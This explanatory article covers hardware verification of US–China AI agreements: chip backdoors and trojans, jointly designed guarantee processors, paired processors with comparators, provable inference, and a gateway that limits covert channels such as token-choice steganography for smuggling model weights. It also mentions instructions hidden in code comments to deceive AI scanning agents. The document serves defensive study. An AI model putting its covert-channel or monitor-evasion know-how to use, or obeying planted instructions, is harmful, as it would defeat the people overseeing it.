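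Five of the bugs were in OpenTitan's chip logic. Scanning the 23,500 lines of code for that logic cost $146. Flaws in a chip's logic or permanent start-up code are particularly serious because nobody can correct them once the chip is made.

The agents needed to know each project's security rules, since many of the flaws cause no crash. An earlier version of Caliptra's firmware, for example, accepted certain commands without checking whether the sender had the right to give them. The agents also had to recognise code that was deliberately strange. OpenTitan stores "true" and "false" as two numbers that differ in eight binary digits, so an attacker who flips a single digit can't turn a refusal into an approval.

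The searches were far from complete. MacDonald and colleagues tested the system on an older version of Caliptra with 34 known bugs that developers fixed only after the AI models' training data ended. The better of two models found 17 and the other found 10.

Repeated scans also gave different results. In five scans of the same firmware with one model, the agents reported 25 distinct issues, of which 16 appeared in only one scan and five in exactly two. Ecologists use such counts to estimate how many species they have missed. Their usual formula gives

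(4/5) × 16² / (2 × 5) ≈ 20,

which suggests that at least 20 further issues were within this model's reach. The estimate is rough, because the researchers matched issues by their position in the code, but it shows that a clean scan would be weak evidence.

When more than one maintainer of the same project judged whether a finding was a security bug, they agreed only 51 percent of the time across 56 findings, no better than chance. One reviewer cared more about whether an attacker could exploit a flaw by itself, while another also counted missing safeguards. Experts from two rival states would need to agree on a definition of a security bug before they looked at any code.

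MacDonald and colleagues also assumed that the code they scanned contained nothing meant to deceive the agents, such as instructions hidden in comments. A hostile designer might include such deceptions, or might choose a weakness that looks like a reasonable engineering decision, as the owners of Crypto AG did. Aarne and Petrie suggest an international review in which designers justify every choice, but they accept that a very suspicious state might still refuse a design it had no part in making.

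Making flaws easier to search for helps attackers too. A state that finds a flaw in a published design can report it or keep it for later use, and the other state can't tell whether it has kept one. The best protection is for both states to search thoroughly before they manufacture anything.

### RISC-V and the politics of open hardware

OpenTitan and Caliptra both use processors based on RISC-V, an open instruction set. An instruction set is the list of commands a processor can carry out. Anybody can build a RISC-V processor without paying for a licence, but they can keep their design secret, so an inspector can't tell from a RISC-V label whether a chip has a backdoor.

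China values RISC-V because no foreign company can withdraw the licence. The organisation that maintains the standard moved its legal home from the United States to Switzerland in 2020, after members worried about American trade restrictions. The Chinese Academy of Sciences publishes the design of a fast RISC-V processor called XiangShan. In March 2025 Reuters reported that eight Chinese government bodies were drafting guidance to encourage the use of RISC-V nationwide. One of them was the Cyberspace Administration, which summoned Nvidia four months later.

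American policy on open hardware is mixed. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, has paid for open-source chip-design software, and American companies lead the main open security projects. Microsoft announced plans in 2026 to open the firmware of a security module in its servers, arguing in *Enforcing trust and transparency* that openness lets customers and regulators check the design. But in 2023 a bipartisan group of lawmakers asked the Commerce Department how it would stop China from using RISC-V to get around export controls. The department told them in 2024 that it was reviewing the risks.

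The lawmakers worry that American engineers are helping a rival become independent of American technology. Defenders of RISC-V reply that the standard is already public, so restrictions would mostly keep Americans out of later work on it. Their argument is stronger for the instruction set than for new security designs, where American companies still contribute much of the expertise.

Some cooperation already exists. ABI Research's *How Open-Source Frameworks Are Quietly Displacing Proprietary Security IP Blocks* lists Futurewei, Huawei's American research arm, and the Shanghai company VeriSilicon as members of the CHIPS Alliance, alongside Google and Nvidia. If the US government restricted this cooperation, Chinese engineers could still read the published designs but would have less chance to question the designers.

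## Could rivals design and make a chip together?

Rivals can study a published design, but they had no part in making it. Aarne and Petrie expect the most suspicious states to accept only a new design that those states helped create, and propose an international body to organise the work and supervise the factories. Their scheme, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), gives each AI chip the rule-checking processor described earlier, which they call a guarantee processor, and the tamper-resistant enclosure. Only these added parts would need a joint design, and an ordinary company could still supply the AI chip.

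### Explaining every choice to a rival

To plant a weakness, a designer usually has to make at least one choice that suits the weakness better than it suits the chip's official purpose. In a joint project, engineers from the rival state can ask why the designer chose it over the alternatives. If the answer doesn't convince them, the group picks another option. Aarne and Petrie expect this process to produce a design that no major participant suspects.

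The history of Dual_EC_DRBG supports them, because NIST approved the standard despite the alarming answer to Kelsey's question about *Q*. A Chinese engineer with a veto would probably have refused *Q* unless the NSA had generated it by a public procedure.

Even a public procedure leaves room for cheating. In *How to Manipulate Curve Standards* (2015), Daniel Bernstein, Tanja Lange and colleagues studied how an attacker could choose an elliptic curve's constants while appearing to follow fair rules. The attacker tries different starting numbers, hash functions and other details, with a respectable reason for each choice, and keeps a version that produces a weak curve. Under a plausible reading of the rules of Brainpool, a German-led standards group, an attacker could exploit a weakness that affects only one curve in a million.

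Two states could prevent this by agreeing on every detail of the procedure first and then choosing the starting number with the coin flip described earlier. But most decisions about a chip, such as where to put a tamper sensor, require engineering judgement, and the partners would have to settle those by argument.

### What rivals have agreed on before

In 1997 NIST began an open competition to replace the ageing DES cipher instead of asking the NSA for a design. Fifteen ciphers qualified. The competitors attacked one another's ciphers and argued about the results at three public conferences. In October 2000 NIST chose Rijndael, by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, and it became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) the following year. Daemen and Rijmen had explained how they constructed the cipher's scrambling table, and said that anyone who suspected a trapdoor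 in it could replace the table. In 2003 the US government approved AES for top-secret information.

The competition is good evidence that open argument can make a design widely trusted. It is weaker evidence about rivals, because no Chinese team entered and an American agency made the decision. Chinese rules still require China's own cipher, SM4, in many systems. However, the international standards organisation ISO adopted SM4 in 2021, so delegates can evidently approve a rival state's cipher when everyone can examine it.

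The NSA's ciphers Simon and Speck met more resistance. The agency published them in 2013 for use in small devices, and the American delegation proposed them to ISO. Researchers found no practical attack on the full versions, but delegates from several countries, including Germany, Japan and Israel, remembered Dual_EC and wanted the NSA to explain its design choices. Reuters reported in September 2017 that the agency had withdrawn the weaker versions. The NSA also published notes on the design, which critics found incomplete, and in April 2018 the ISO committee abandoned both ciphers. A different ISO committee included them in standards for radio tags later that year.

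The objectors mostly came from countries friendly to the United States, and they rejected ciphers with no known serious flaw. China would presumably ask for at least as much explanation of a chip.

The closest precedent for a verification chip is the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small chip that stores keys and start-up measurements in ordinary computers. An industry group led by American companies wrote the TPM specification. Chinese authorities did not want foreign cryptography used for this purpose, and in 2007 they published a rival specification, the Trusted Cryptography Module, with Chinese algorithms. For years many manufacturers sold computers in China without a working TPM.

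The next version, TPM 2.0, let chipmakers choose among algorithms, including Chinese ones, and China was among the countries that approved it as an international standard in 2015. But China also continued with its own standards, one of which describes a control module that starts before the main processor and checks it.

The two countries agreed on what a security chip should do and how other equipment should communicate with it, but not on one set of ciphers or a shared factory. A joint verification chip would go well beyond anything they have standardised together.

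### Which parts need a new design?

Aarne and Petrie suggest that the partners could adapt existing open projects for the software and digital logic instead of designing everything from scratch. They think the case for a new joint design is strongest for the enclosure, which is harder to check afterwards.

| Part | How a rival can check it | Likely approach |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware and software | Read the code, prove important properties, build identical copies | Adapt an open project |
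| Logic of the guarantee processor | Read the design, prove important properties | Adapt an open project |
| Finished guarantee processor | Watch its manufacture, take samples apart | Use a supervised factory |
| Secure enclosure | Try to break into samples | Design a new one together |
| AI chip | Very little | Treat it as untrusted |

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) suggests passing all data between the AI chip and the wider network through the guarantee processor, to keep the chip outside the trusted part. The processor could replace the chip's network card, which other companies can already make. Engineers would still have to confirm that the processor controls what it is supposed to. Baker and colleagues warn that a flawless root of trust could be a decoy with no real connection to the rest of the chip.

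The device could measure the electrical properties of a fine conductive mesh embedded in the enclosure's wall and calculate a secret key from them. Drilling through the wall changes these properties, so the device can no longer produce the key or sign reports. This method needs no battery, but calculating the key may take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks. Petrie and Aarne suggest adding sensors that react within milliseconds.

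Aarne and Petrie found only four products with the highest American rating for this kind of protection, from IBM and a company called Private Machines. Nobody has publicly broken these products, though they may not withstand an attack by a state. AI chips also give off far more heat than such devices normally do. The manufacturers reveal little about how their products work, but Aarne and Petrie see little point in secrecy under a treaty, because the most likely attackers are the member states, which would know the design anyway.

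If the partners couldn't agree on one enclosure, each bloc could make the enclosures for the other's chips. Each would then want to make its enclosures as strong as possible. The bloc using the chips might fear a backdoor in the enclosure, but it could keep the makers out of its data centres. Aarne and Petrie would not use this exchange for the guarantee processor, because a deliberate flaw there could let one bloc restrict the other's chips.

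### A factory with two sets of inspectors

Aarne and Petrie propose that, once the partners have a design, the factory's tools should accept only that design. Changing it would require permission from a representative of the international body. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) similarly proposes inspecting factories to confirm that they make only authorised chips.

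Locking the tools is difficult because a lithography machine copies whatever pattern is on its masks. A 28-nanometre chip needs several dozen masks, and altering one could be enough to insert a dopant trojan like the one from 2013. The lock would therefore have to recognise each approved mask, and both sides would have to inspect the masks and guard them between uses.

Cameras and representatives of each major bloc would watch the factory continuously. A week has 168 hours, so each bloc would need at least five people to keep one post staffed. Aarne and Petrie also want background checks on factory workers to look for links to intelligence agencies. A worker's own government would supply many of the records and could hide such a link, so the checks would be least reliable for the workers who had one.

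The finished chips would then go to laboratories that the manufacturer doesn't run, with chance deciding which laboratory receives each chip. Suppose there are *m* laboratories, one of them dishonest, and a saboteur has altered *n* chips. If each chip goes to a laboratory independently, the chance that all the altered ones reach the dishonest laboratory is

(1/*m*)^*n*.

This probability is 1 in 1,024 with four laboratories and five altered chips, but 1 in 4 with only one altered chip. Like destructive sampling, the method therefore works much better against a large fleet of rigged chips than against one rigged verification device. It also still depends on honest laboratories recognising a trojan.

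The chips would travel between sites in sealed, tamper-evident packages. Devices would also be assigned to customers at random, so that a saboteur couldn't direct a bad batch to a particular data centre. Inspectors would test a random sample intensively, and independent researchers could obtain randomly chosen devices to attack. Aarne and Petrie propose publishing the whole procedure and paying outside groups, including intelligence agencies, for finding ways to corrupt it.

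They conclude that even an imperfect version would make the factory a less attractive target than other parts of the system. A saboteur would have to alter several machines in front of inspectors, influence the random assignments and then hope to escape the sampling. This argument is persuasive if the obstacles are independent, but a host government might be able to pressure the factory's engineers, its guards and a local laboratory at once. Rekhi and colleagues gave their highest threat scores to this kind of collusion between people at different stages.

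Making the chips domestically would not remove the danger for either state. Researcher Matthew Hicks, who helped build the one-gate trojan of 2016, says in Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Backdoors* that it is unrealistic to assume a domestic factory would have no spies.

### Why one safeguard isn't enough

In their survey, Ilhan and colleagues found no countermeasure that was sufficient by itself. At ASML, which makes lithography machines, Ilhan works with large chipmakers, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's biographical page, *Aytunç Ilhan*.

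Split manufacturing is a good but incomplete safeguard. One foundry makes the layers that contain the transistors, and another adds the wiring above them. The first foundry doesn't know what the circuit does, so its staff have trouble deciding where to insert a trojan. But design software follows predictable patterns, such as placing connected cells close together, and researchers have used these patterns to work out missing connections.

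Another technique, logic locking, adds gates that make the chip malfunction without a secret key. Engineers can combine the two methods by building the key into the second foundry's wiring.

Both techniques were developed for companies that trust their designers but not their foundries. In a joint project, each government would have the complete design and could give it to a foundry under its influence. The partners would need safeguards such as random selection and inspection under a microscope, which still work when the saboteur knows everything about the chip.

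Ilhan and colleagues recommend layers of protection, neutral inspectors, and that factories share data in a form that protects their trade secrets. The layers resemble the tiers in *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026), where a quick power measurement screens every device, people examine the few that look unusual, and even fewer undergo a full forensic examination.

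American defence planners have also looked for a level of assurance between complete control and none. In 2017 a working group of the NDIA, a defence industry association, assessed which methods could practically let commercial factories make sensitive military chips. It recommended a new review process for selected chips. The group only had to satisfy its own government and could tailor the rules to each use.

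A treaty chip would belong in the strictest tier. Its makers would need only a few hundred units, so they could measure the power use of every one and examine a large share under a microscope. No neutral organisation now has the staff or legal powers to supervise this for both Washington and Beijing. The IAEA comes closest in its methods, but its expertise is in nuclear material.

### Trade secrets, export rules and hosts

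Foundries guard the details of their processes even from customers. Researchers who use commercial foundries have to sign secrecy agreements that prevent others from reproducing their work, according to *How non-disclosure agreements hinder chip research*, an article in Eindhoven University of Technology's Cursor. Journal reviewers often have to accept results they can't check. Treaty inspectors would need much more access than reviewers get.

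Cryptography could keep part of the design confidential. *BlindMarket* (2026) presents a system in which a customer checks that a design block has the required properties before buying it, without seeing the block or relying on a trusted third party. This would help if a company refused to publish one component, but it would not show what a foundry later did with the design.

Baker and colleagues think disclosure might harm companies less than they fear, partly because thieves have reportedly already stolen much of the leading AI chip technology. That argument is unlikely to reassure many chipmakers. An old manufacturing process is easier to open to inspectors because its secrets have lost much of their commercial value.

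Export rules are another obstacle. The United States restricts how Americans can help make advanced chips in China, and showing controlled technology to a Chinese engineer can count as an export even inside the United States. Companies that accept American chip subsidies also face limits on joint research with Chinese organisations. But in 2020 the Commerce Department let American companies share some technology with Huawei for standards work, after worries that the companies would lose influence in standards bodies. A joint verification project would need a similar exemption, and probably a Chinese equivalent.

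Whoever hosted the factory would control the building, the electricity and most of the workforce. Two factories, one in each bloc, could make the same chip, but neither side would fully trust the other's half of the supply. A factory in a third country might be more acceptable. Singapore has working relations with both powers and can produce 28-nanometre chips, but the plant that makes them belongs to UMC, a Taiwanese company, so China might not consider it neutral.

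### The cost of a joint chip

Designing a leading-edge chip costs about $50–100 million, making it costs about another $100 million, and building a factory costs about $20 billion, according to the CST, a council that advises the British government on science. The partners would therefore want to supervise an existing factory instead of building one.

Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that data-centre owners would tolerate an extra 1–2 percent in cost, or 5 percent if regulation required it. With strong political support, they might accept 20 percent. For 100,000 AI chips at $30,000 each, 5 percent is $150 million. That would almost pay for designing and making one leading-edge chip, and several data centres could split the cost. Inspectors would cost extra.

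Time may be a bigger problem. Petrie and Aarne estimate that companies would need one to four years to add the new hardware to all leading AI chips. Another 2.7 to 3.9 years would pass before older chips were no longer useful for frontier AI development. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from when manufacturers start work, not counting negotiations. The AES competition, which involved no manufacturing, took almost five years to produce a published cipher.

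Adding separate hardware to existing chips would be faster. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years. A jointly supervised version would probably take longer because a second government would have to approve every decision.

### Would an older process do?

The United States and China both have factories that make 28-nanometre chips, and the strictest American controls on chip manufacturing apply to newer generations. Using an older process would therefore ease the legal problems as well as the inspection problems discussed earlier. Whether the chip would be fast enough depends on what it is used for.

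Petrie and Aarne would like a guarantee processor to be able to repeat the work of one computing unit in a Blackwell chip, which they put at about 1/192 of the chip's computing power. Blackwell performs roughly 4,500 trillion simple 8-bit operations per second, so the processor would need to perform about 23 trillion. Google's first Tensor Processing Unit, which entered service in 2015 and was made on a 28-nanometre process, reached 92 trillion. A chip made on that older process could therefore do enough arithmetic, although Google's had slow memory and used simpler number formats than AI training does.

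Inspection would be slow, however. A quarter of the Google chip would cover up to about 80 square millimetres, and photographing one layer would take about four months at the pace of the German microscope tests described earlier. One layer of a 5-square-millimetre fingerprinting chip would take about eight days. A state could reasonably insist on microscope inspections of the smaller chip, which is a strong argument for starting with a device that only records traffic.

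### A data centre that both sides run

To check the recorded traffic, the two sides would still need the guarded computing facility described at the start. Scher and Thiergart want states to build data centres for such work, which all parties would trust not to leak information. They call this infrastructure "a tall order" and list it among the projects states should start early.

In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) describes a similar neutral data centre overseen by both sides, where the host could keep its data secret and the inspector could keep its tests secret. Keeping the tests secret matters because a host that knew them could prepare computations to pass them, and because a test of an AI model's knowledge of biological weapons might itself contain dangerous information.

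Harack thinks today's confidential computing is good enough for many commercial checks but would not count on it to withstand a determined effort by the United States or China. A building that the rivals ran and guarded together could make up for some of this weakness. If the machines inside had no outside connection and released only a short verdict, a backdoor in their processors would have few ways to send out secrets. The backdoor could still falsify the verdict, so the rivals would also need to check the machines' answers.

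The partners would have to choose the data centre's location, maintain its equipment and admit staff whom both sides accepted. The supervised factory raises the same problems, but a data centre can use chips already on the market.

### American and Chinese work so far

American and Chinese specialists have cooperated on verification before. In the 1990s, scientists from their nuclear weapons laboratories discussed arms control technology, and in July 1998 they demonstrated equipment in Beijing for guarding and accounting for nuclear material. The exchanges ended after a 1999 congressional report accused China of stealing American weapons secrets. In 2016 the two countries opened a jointly built centre for nuclear security training in Beijing.

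Their official work on AI has been more limited. The governments held talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but they announced no way to verify this.

Unofficial meetings have gone further. At the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Venice in September 2024, Western and Chinese scientists called for international funds to develop verification methods that protect privacy, which they said states might eventually use to check one another's claims about large training runs. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency to which both countries belong, has also considered flexHEG. Its *AI Standards for Global Impact* describes the idea as a possible basis for rules that several states set and update together.

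As of December 2026, nobody has announced an American–Chinese project to design or make a verification chip. Engineers from both countries could start with a small enclosure that they design together and then try to break into. This would test Aarne and Petrie's main assumption, that suspicious partners can talk each other out of bad choices, before anyone had to open a foundry to inspectors.

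## Can each side rely only on its own chips?

Designing and making a chip together would take years, and nobody has begun. Two rivals could start sooner if each made its own hardware and they connected the two sets so that each side's chips checked the other's. A rigged chip might then cause a disagreement, but it would have trouble getting a false report accepted or leaking a secret.

### Two processors and a comparator

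Aarne and Petrie outline a simple version for their guarantee processors. Each bloc makes its own processor to the same specification, and all data pass through both. The device releases the result if the two outputs match and can lock down if they differ. A backdoor in the American processor would be useless unless the Chinese one contained a matching backdoor. Countries outside both blocs could also rely on the device if they believed the blocs weren't colluding.

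Somebody still has to make the part that compares the outputs. If that part always reported a match, a rigged processor could send any output undetected. Aarne and Petrie write that both sides would have to trust the enclosure around this part. They suggest the nested enclosures described earlier, one from each bloc, but do not specify the electronics inside.

Each bloc could supply its own comparator, connected in series so that a result has to pass both. Comparing bits takes very few gates, so these chips could also be small enough to check under a microscope. But the last comparator could still alter a result after it has passed the other one, so the side that didn't supply it needs a way to see exactly what leaves the device.

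The second processor would add to the cost. Aarne and Petrie give an example in which security measures rise from 5 to 10 percent of the AI chip's price, or from $1,500 to $3,000 on a $30,000 chip. They doubt the added cost would rule out the idea.

Aircraft, railways and spacecraft already use computers that compare their results, mainly to catch accidental faults. Cankaya describes two research projects that use the same principle to defend against attacks. N-Variant Systems runs differently built versions of a program and withholds the output until they agree, so an attacker needs one input that defeats every version. SAFER PATH uses a small trusted component to coordinate many commercial processors that might contain trojans. Its prototype had 30 identical cores on one programmable chip, so it tested the coordination but not the diversity of processors that the security depends on.

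Chips from rival blocs may also be less diverse than they look. If both processors contained a design block from the same company, or came from the same foundry, one saboteur could alter both. Each bloc would have to use its own suppliers at every stage, starting with the design software. This is easier with older manufacturing processes.

Even two genuinely different processors can leak a little information when their outputs don't match. Suppose the inspector's processor handles the host's secrets, and its makers want to know whether a certain fact is true. The processor can't add the answer to its output, because the output would no longer match that of the host's processor. But its makers can design it to give a wrong result when the answer is yes. The comparator then blocks the result, and the inspector learns the answer from the fact that no result comes out. Cankaya credits the cryptographers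 Yen and Joye with describing this kind of leak.

Each deliberate fault reveals one bit if the inspector is waiting for a single result. It can reveal more if the processor chooses which of several results to spoil. Among 1,024 results, the position of one fault conveys ten bits, as much as the rigged silo sensor needed. Combining all the results into a single pass or fail would reduce this to about one bit. Cankaya also wants the two sides to agree on how many faults they will tolerate before they investigate.

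### Checking a fast chip with a slow one

Paired processors suit simple tasks such as computing fingerprints. But rerunning a large AI model takes a powerful AI chip, which the inspector's country may not make. A Chinese inspector in Texas, for example, might have to use Nvidia hardware and would want a small Chinese computer to check its results.

TrustGuard, a research prototype that Cankaya considers the most relevant precedent, puts a small device called a sentry between an untrusted processor and the outside world. The sentry repeats the processor's arithmetic and releases an output only if the results agree. It leaves scheduling and memory management to the processor and uses cryptography to check that the memory contents are correct. The prototype's design is only 3,543 lines of code, short enough for a formal proof to be realistic. But AI computation is mostly arithmetic, so a sentry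 that repeated all of it would have to be nearly as powerful as the chip it was checking.

For AI, Cankaya proposes a blinded re-computation instead:

1. The host states that a certain model, given certain inputs, produced a certain output.
2. The inspector's small trusted computer passes the model and the inputs to a fast, untrusted AI chip, but keeps the claimed output to itself.
3. The AI chip runs the computation and returns its result.
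4. The small computer compares the result with the host's claim.

A rigged AI chip can't copy the claimed output without access to it. This protection is weaker if the host's own industry made the chip, because the host also supplies the inputs and could hide the false output in a long prompt for the chip to find and return. The inspector could guard against this by slowly repeating a few randomly chosen tests on its own country's processors.

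### What do cryptographic proofs cost?

With a zero-knowledge proof, the inspector wouldn't need to bring any hardware near the host's secrets. The host would use its own computers to prove that a particular model had produced a particular output, and the inspector would check the proof at home. A rigged chip couldn't help the host cheat, because the host would have only a negligible chance of producing a valid proof of a false claim.

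Until recently, these proofs took a great deal of computing time. zkLLM, an early system for large language models, took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip to prove a computation with 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) and a model with 13 billion parameters, according to Cankaya. On November 2, 2026, the AI company Anthropic and academic partners published FlashProve, which proves the outputs of Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters. FlashProve handles 110 tokens per second on one H100, Razzaq (2026) reports in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*.

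That is still 70 to 95 times what it takes to run the model, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. *Sable* (2026), which presents a competing system, puts zkLLM's proving time at 30.2 trillionths of a second per parameter per token, and FlashProve's at 0.56. Part of the improvement comes from faster chips, and the FlashProve figure counts only the parameters the model uses for each token.

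An overhead of 70 times would be impractical for every answer a data centre produces, but an inspector needs to check only a sample. At FlashProve's speed, one H100 could prove 3,200 answers of 1,000 tokens each in about eight hours. zkLLM would have taken two weeks to prove the same number of tokens, even though its model was much smaller. However, FlashProve's tests used a context of 1,024 tokens, and many real requests are far longer. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) mentions "verifying compliance with AI pacing requirements" as a possible use.

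FlashProve works with whole numbers, while AI chips use floating-point numbers, which they round after each step. Song (2026) argues in *FlashProve-Next* that the results of the two kinds of arithmetic diverge in long texts, or when two possible next words are almost equally likely. An honest host might then be unable to prove an answer that its chips produced, which would look like cheating under a treaty.

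Song's own system leaves the original computation unchanged and proves that randomly chosen parts of it are correct to within normal rounding error. A proof for a small model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds. At the default settings, however, just under half the computation behind every answer could be false with no chance of detection. Song chose these settings to catch companies that secretly substitute a cheaper model, but a treaty partner could skip almost half the declared work and use the spare capacity for a secret project. Reducing the undetectable share to a tenth takes 2,073 samples instead of 315, and about 6.6 times as much work.

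A faster method records the model's intermediate values and then reveals a few that the inspector picks. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that committing to all the values took 5.8 milliseconds, while zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove the output of a model with 7 billion parameters. But each check reveals some of the model's parameters, so a host with a secret model would allow it only inside a guarded facility.

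None of these proofs shows what else the host's chips did. Song points out that a proof shows that the host has a record of a valid computation, but not which chip carried it out. A host could prove every declared answer and still train a forbidden model on other chips in the same building. To make that harder, the inspector needs a record of everything that leaves the building.

### One packet through the gateway

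Cankaya and colleagues call their fingerprinting device a Secure Gateway Device. Suppose an AI server sends out a packet of data carrying part of a chatbot's answer to a customer. The packet goes through the gateway before the data centre encrypts it for the internet.

A first processor rewrites the packet's header, which contains addresses and other technical details. Computers can choose some of these values freely, so they could use them to send coded messages. For example, a computer that chooses between port numbers 5000 and 5001 can send one bit with each connection. At 1,000 connections per second, that is about 10 megabytes a day. The processor replaces such values with results from the coin flips described earlier and sets unused padding to zero. It keeps a table of the original values so that replies still reach the right program.

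The gateway then holds the packet and releases it on a fixed schedule, which removes any message hidden in the gaps between packets. The host could still signal through the number of packets it sends in each interval. A 100-gigabit link can carry about 625,000 small packets in 10 milliseconds, so the host could convey 19 bits by choosing how many to send. It could convey far more through the order of packets from different connections. Cankaya and colleagues would therefore give each connection a fixed number of packets per interval and always send the connections in the same order.

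A hash processor that the inspector relies on computes a fingerprint of the packet's contents, usually together with those of other packets. Grouping packets keeps the inspector from working out very short messages by guessing. If each fingerprint covered one token, the inspector could compute the fingerprints of all 200,000 or so possible tokens and find the match. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a chip as fast as those used for mining Bitcoin could work out a meaningful sequence of almost seven tokens within a month. Fingerprinting 100 packets together makes such guessing infeasible.

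The fingerprint leaves on its own optical fibre. A splitter, which in its simplest form is two strands of glass fused together, sends part of the light to the inspector and part to the host. The host recomputes the fingerprint from its stored copy of the traffic and compares the two, so it can check that the inspector's processor is sending only what it should.

The hash processor could still hide a signal in the timing or wavelength of its light. The host therefore receives the light with its own equipment, turns it into an electrical signal and sends it on as new light at a regular pace. A second splitter returns a copy to the inspector's processor, which checks that the host hasn't changed the fingerprint. Both sides record when the fingerprint arrived, because a timestamp from the device could contain hidden bits.

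| Part | Who relies on it | How the other side checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Random-number generators | Each side relies on its own | Both commit to their numbers before revealing them |
| Header processor | Neither has to | Both watch its output and compare it with the agreed numbers |
| Hash processor | Inspector | The host recomputes every fingerprint |
| Equipment that re-sends the fingerprints | Host | The inspector compares the fingerprints before and after |
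| Glass splitters | Both | Either side can examine the glass |

Supporters have nicknamed this type of arrangement the Glass Perimeter, because only glass connects one side's electronics to the other's.

Suppose a fingerprint covers 150 packets with one token each, and the chatbot gave two answers of 120 and 70 tokens. The fingerprint covers the whole first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second. If the inspector later selects this fingerprint for audit, the host has to deliver both questions and the covered parts of the answers to the guarded computing facility, which reruns the model. As calculated at the start, 3,200 such checks have a 96 percent chance of exposing a host that misreports one record in a thousand.

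In Cankaya's later draft, the guarded facility consists of at least three small groups of computers inside the host's data centre. The host, the inspector and a third party each trust one group. The inspector's requests enter through a data diode, a link that carries information in only one direction because it has a laser only at the sending end and a light detector only at the receiving end. All the computers must agree before a verdict leaves, again through splitters that both sides can watch.

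### How much could still leak?

The host could try to smuggle out a forbidden AI model by hiding it in ordinary chatbot answers and having an accomplice collect them as a customer.

A language model calculates how likely each possible next token is, then usually uses a random number to pick one. If the host could choose the tokens freely, it could hide data in them. The two sides can prevent most of this by fixing the random numbers in advance, so that the later audit shows which token the model should have picked. But small rounding differences between the original run and the audit can change the result when two tokens are almost tied. The inspector then has to accept either token, so the host can send hidden bits by choosing between them.

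Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bit per token would remain. They start from a 2025 experiment by Rinberg and others, in which less than 0.5 percent of a model's capacity for hidden data survived such checks. A vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens could carry at most 17 bits per token, and 0.5 percent of that is roughly 0.1 bit. A data centre with 200,000 processors, each producing 2,000 tokens per second, could therefore leak

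200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second.

At that rate, a one-terabyte model would leak in under three days. This is a worst case, because it assumes that the processors run at full capacity and the host manipulates every answer. But even if the leak were a hundred times slower, the theft would take only about 230 days.

Faked hardware failures leak much less. A cluster of this size would have about 96 real failures a day, and the moment at which a failure cuts off an answer can convey about 13 bits. That is roughly 1,000 bits a day, so leaking the same model this way would take millions of years.

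Cankaya and colleagues propose two remedies for the hidden capacity in answers. The host could record everything that affects rounding, including the hardware, the software versions and which requests the chips processed together. The auditors could then reproduce each answer exactly, on the same type of chip or with software that imitates it. Alternatively, the data centre could send about 50 likely tokens to a separate device, which would add a little noise and choose one. The round trip would take microseconds, compared with about 30 milliseconds to generate a token.

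If the first remedy works completely, the host cannot vary its answers. It could still choose the questions its accomplice asks, and the design does not limit hidden messages going into the data centre.

### Has anyone built the gateway?

When Cankaya and colleagues published their design, they had tested it only as a Python program. The program processed about 39 million bits per second, while a single link of the intended kind carries 100 billion. They expected that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

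Most of the parts already exist. Cankaya points out in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that the German stock exchange monitors its trading network with devices based on reconfigurable chips (FPGAs). Researchers at Rice University built a header scrubber from a programmable network switch. Hashing is not a bottleneck, since twelve hashing circuits with a combined capacity of about 410 gigabits per second would fill 13 percent of an FPGA costing around $4,000.

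Storage would be affordable even with wasteful record-keeping. A host with 100,000 processors would have to keep up to 1,260 petabytes of traffic per year, on hard drives costing about €22.5 million, which is less than 1 percent of the cost of such a data centre.

The combination is still unproven. In the August 2026 version of the draft, Cankaya wrote that the arrangement, in which processors check each other, needed engineering tests and simulated attacks, and that nobody had yet built a header scrubber directly into FPGA circuits. The two sides also need an alarm that goes off when their processors produce different results and that neither side can silence. The engineering company Amodo Design is testing different kinds of network taps and checking whether splitters work reliably on the fastest links.

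### Should states give up on shared chips?

Cankaya advises researchers to "strongly de-prioritize" work on general-purpose processors and AI chips that two rival states could both trust. The draft cites dopant trojans and nuclear arms controllers' failure to agree on any but the simplest electronics. It also notes that even a network tap's light receiver contains a complicated signal processor, and that making such parts trustworthy for just one country's security agencies takes years.

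The point about dopant trojans is weaker than Cankaya suggests, because an electron microscope can reveal them. The argument about time is stronger. Cankaya wants equipment that states could install within weeks or months of an agreement, whereas Petrie and Aarne expect new AI chips to take several years. AI chips already in use would also need monitoring in the meantime.

But a joint chip could offer the accuracy that Baker and colleagues expect from on-chip checks, whereas a gateway records only what goes in and out of the building. A joint chip in a strong enclosure would also have some built-in protection. This could matter in a military data centre, where a host might accept a sealed device but not foreign inspectors.

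Relying only on one's own chips also favours countries that can make them. The United States and China could each supply a hash processor and a small trusted computer, but most other countries would have to get theirs from one of the two. Even a domestic chip carries some risk, since a factory at home can have spies too.

Separate chips are better for a first agreement because their security doesn't depend on a joint project that may never start. Joint work makes more sense for small parts, such as comparators and enclosures, that both sides could examine thoroughly. Cankaya and colleagues say that a transparent design and supply chain would add another layer of protection to their gateway.

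### What the guards still have to do

The gateway is worthless if the host can get data out another way. Somebody has to watch who enters the building and what they touch, inspect the cables, and make sure nobody carries out a hard drive. In Cankaya's plan, the inspector also installs sensors for suspicious radio signals and sounds. These sensors can send out only an alarm, so that they can't be used for spying.

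The two sides also have to keep inspecting the optical parts. A splitter has no electronics, so it is far easier to check than a chip, but someone could replace it with a lookalike that contains electronics. Cankaya suggests making the parts easy to remove, so that either side can demand one at short notice and take it to a laboratory.

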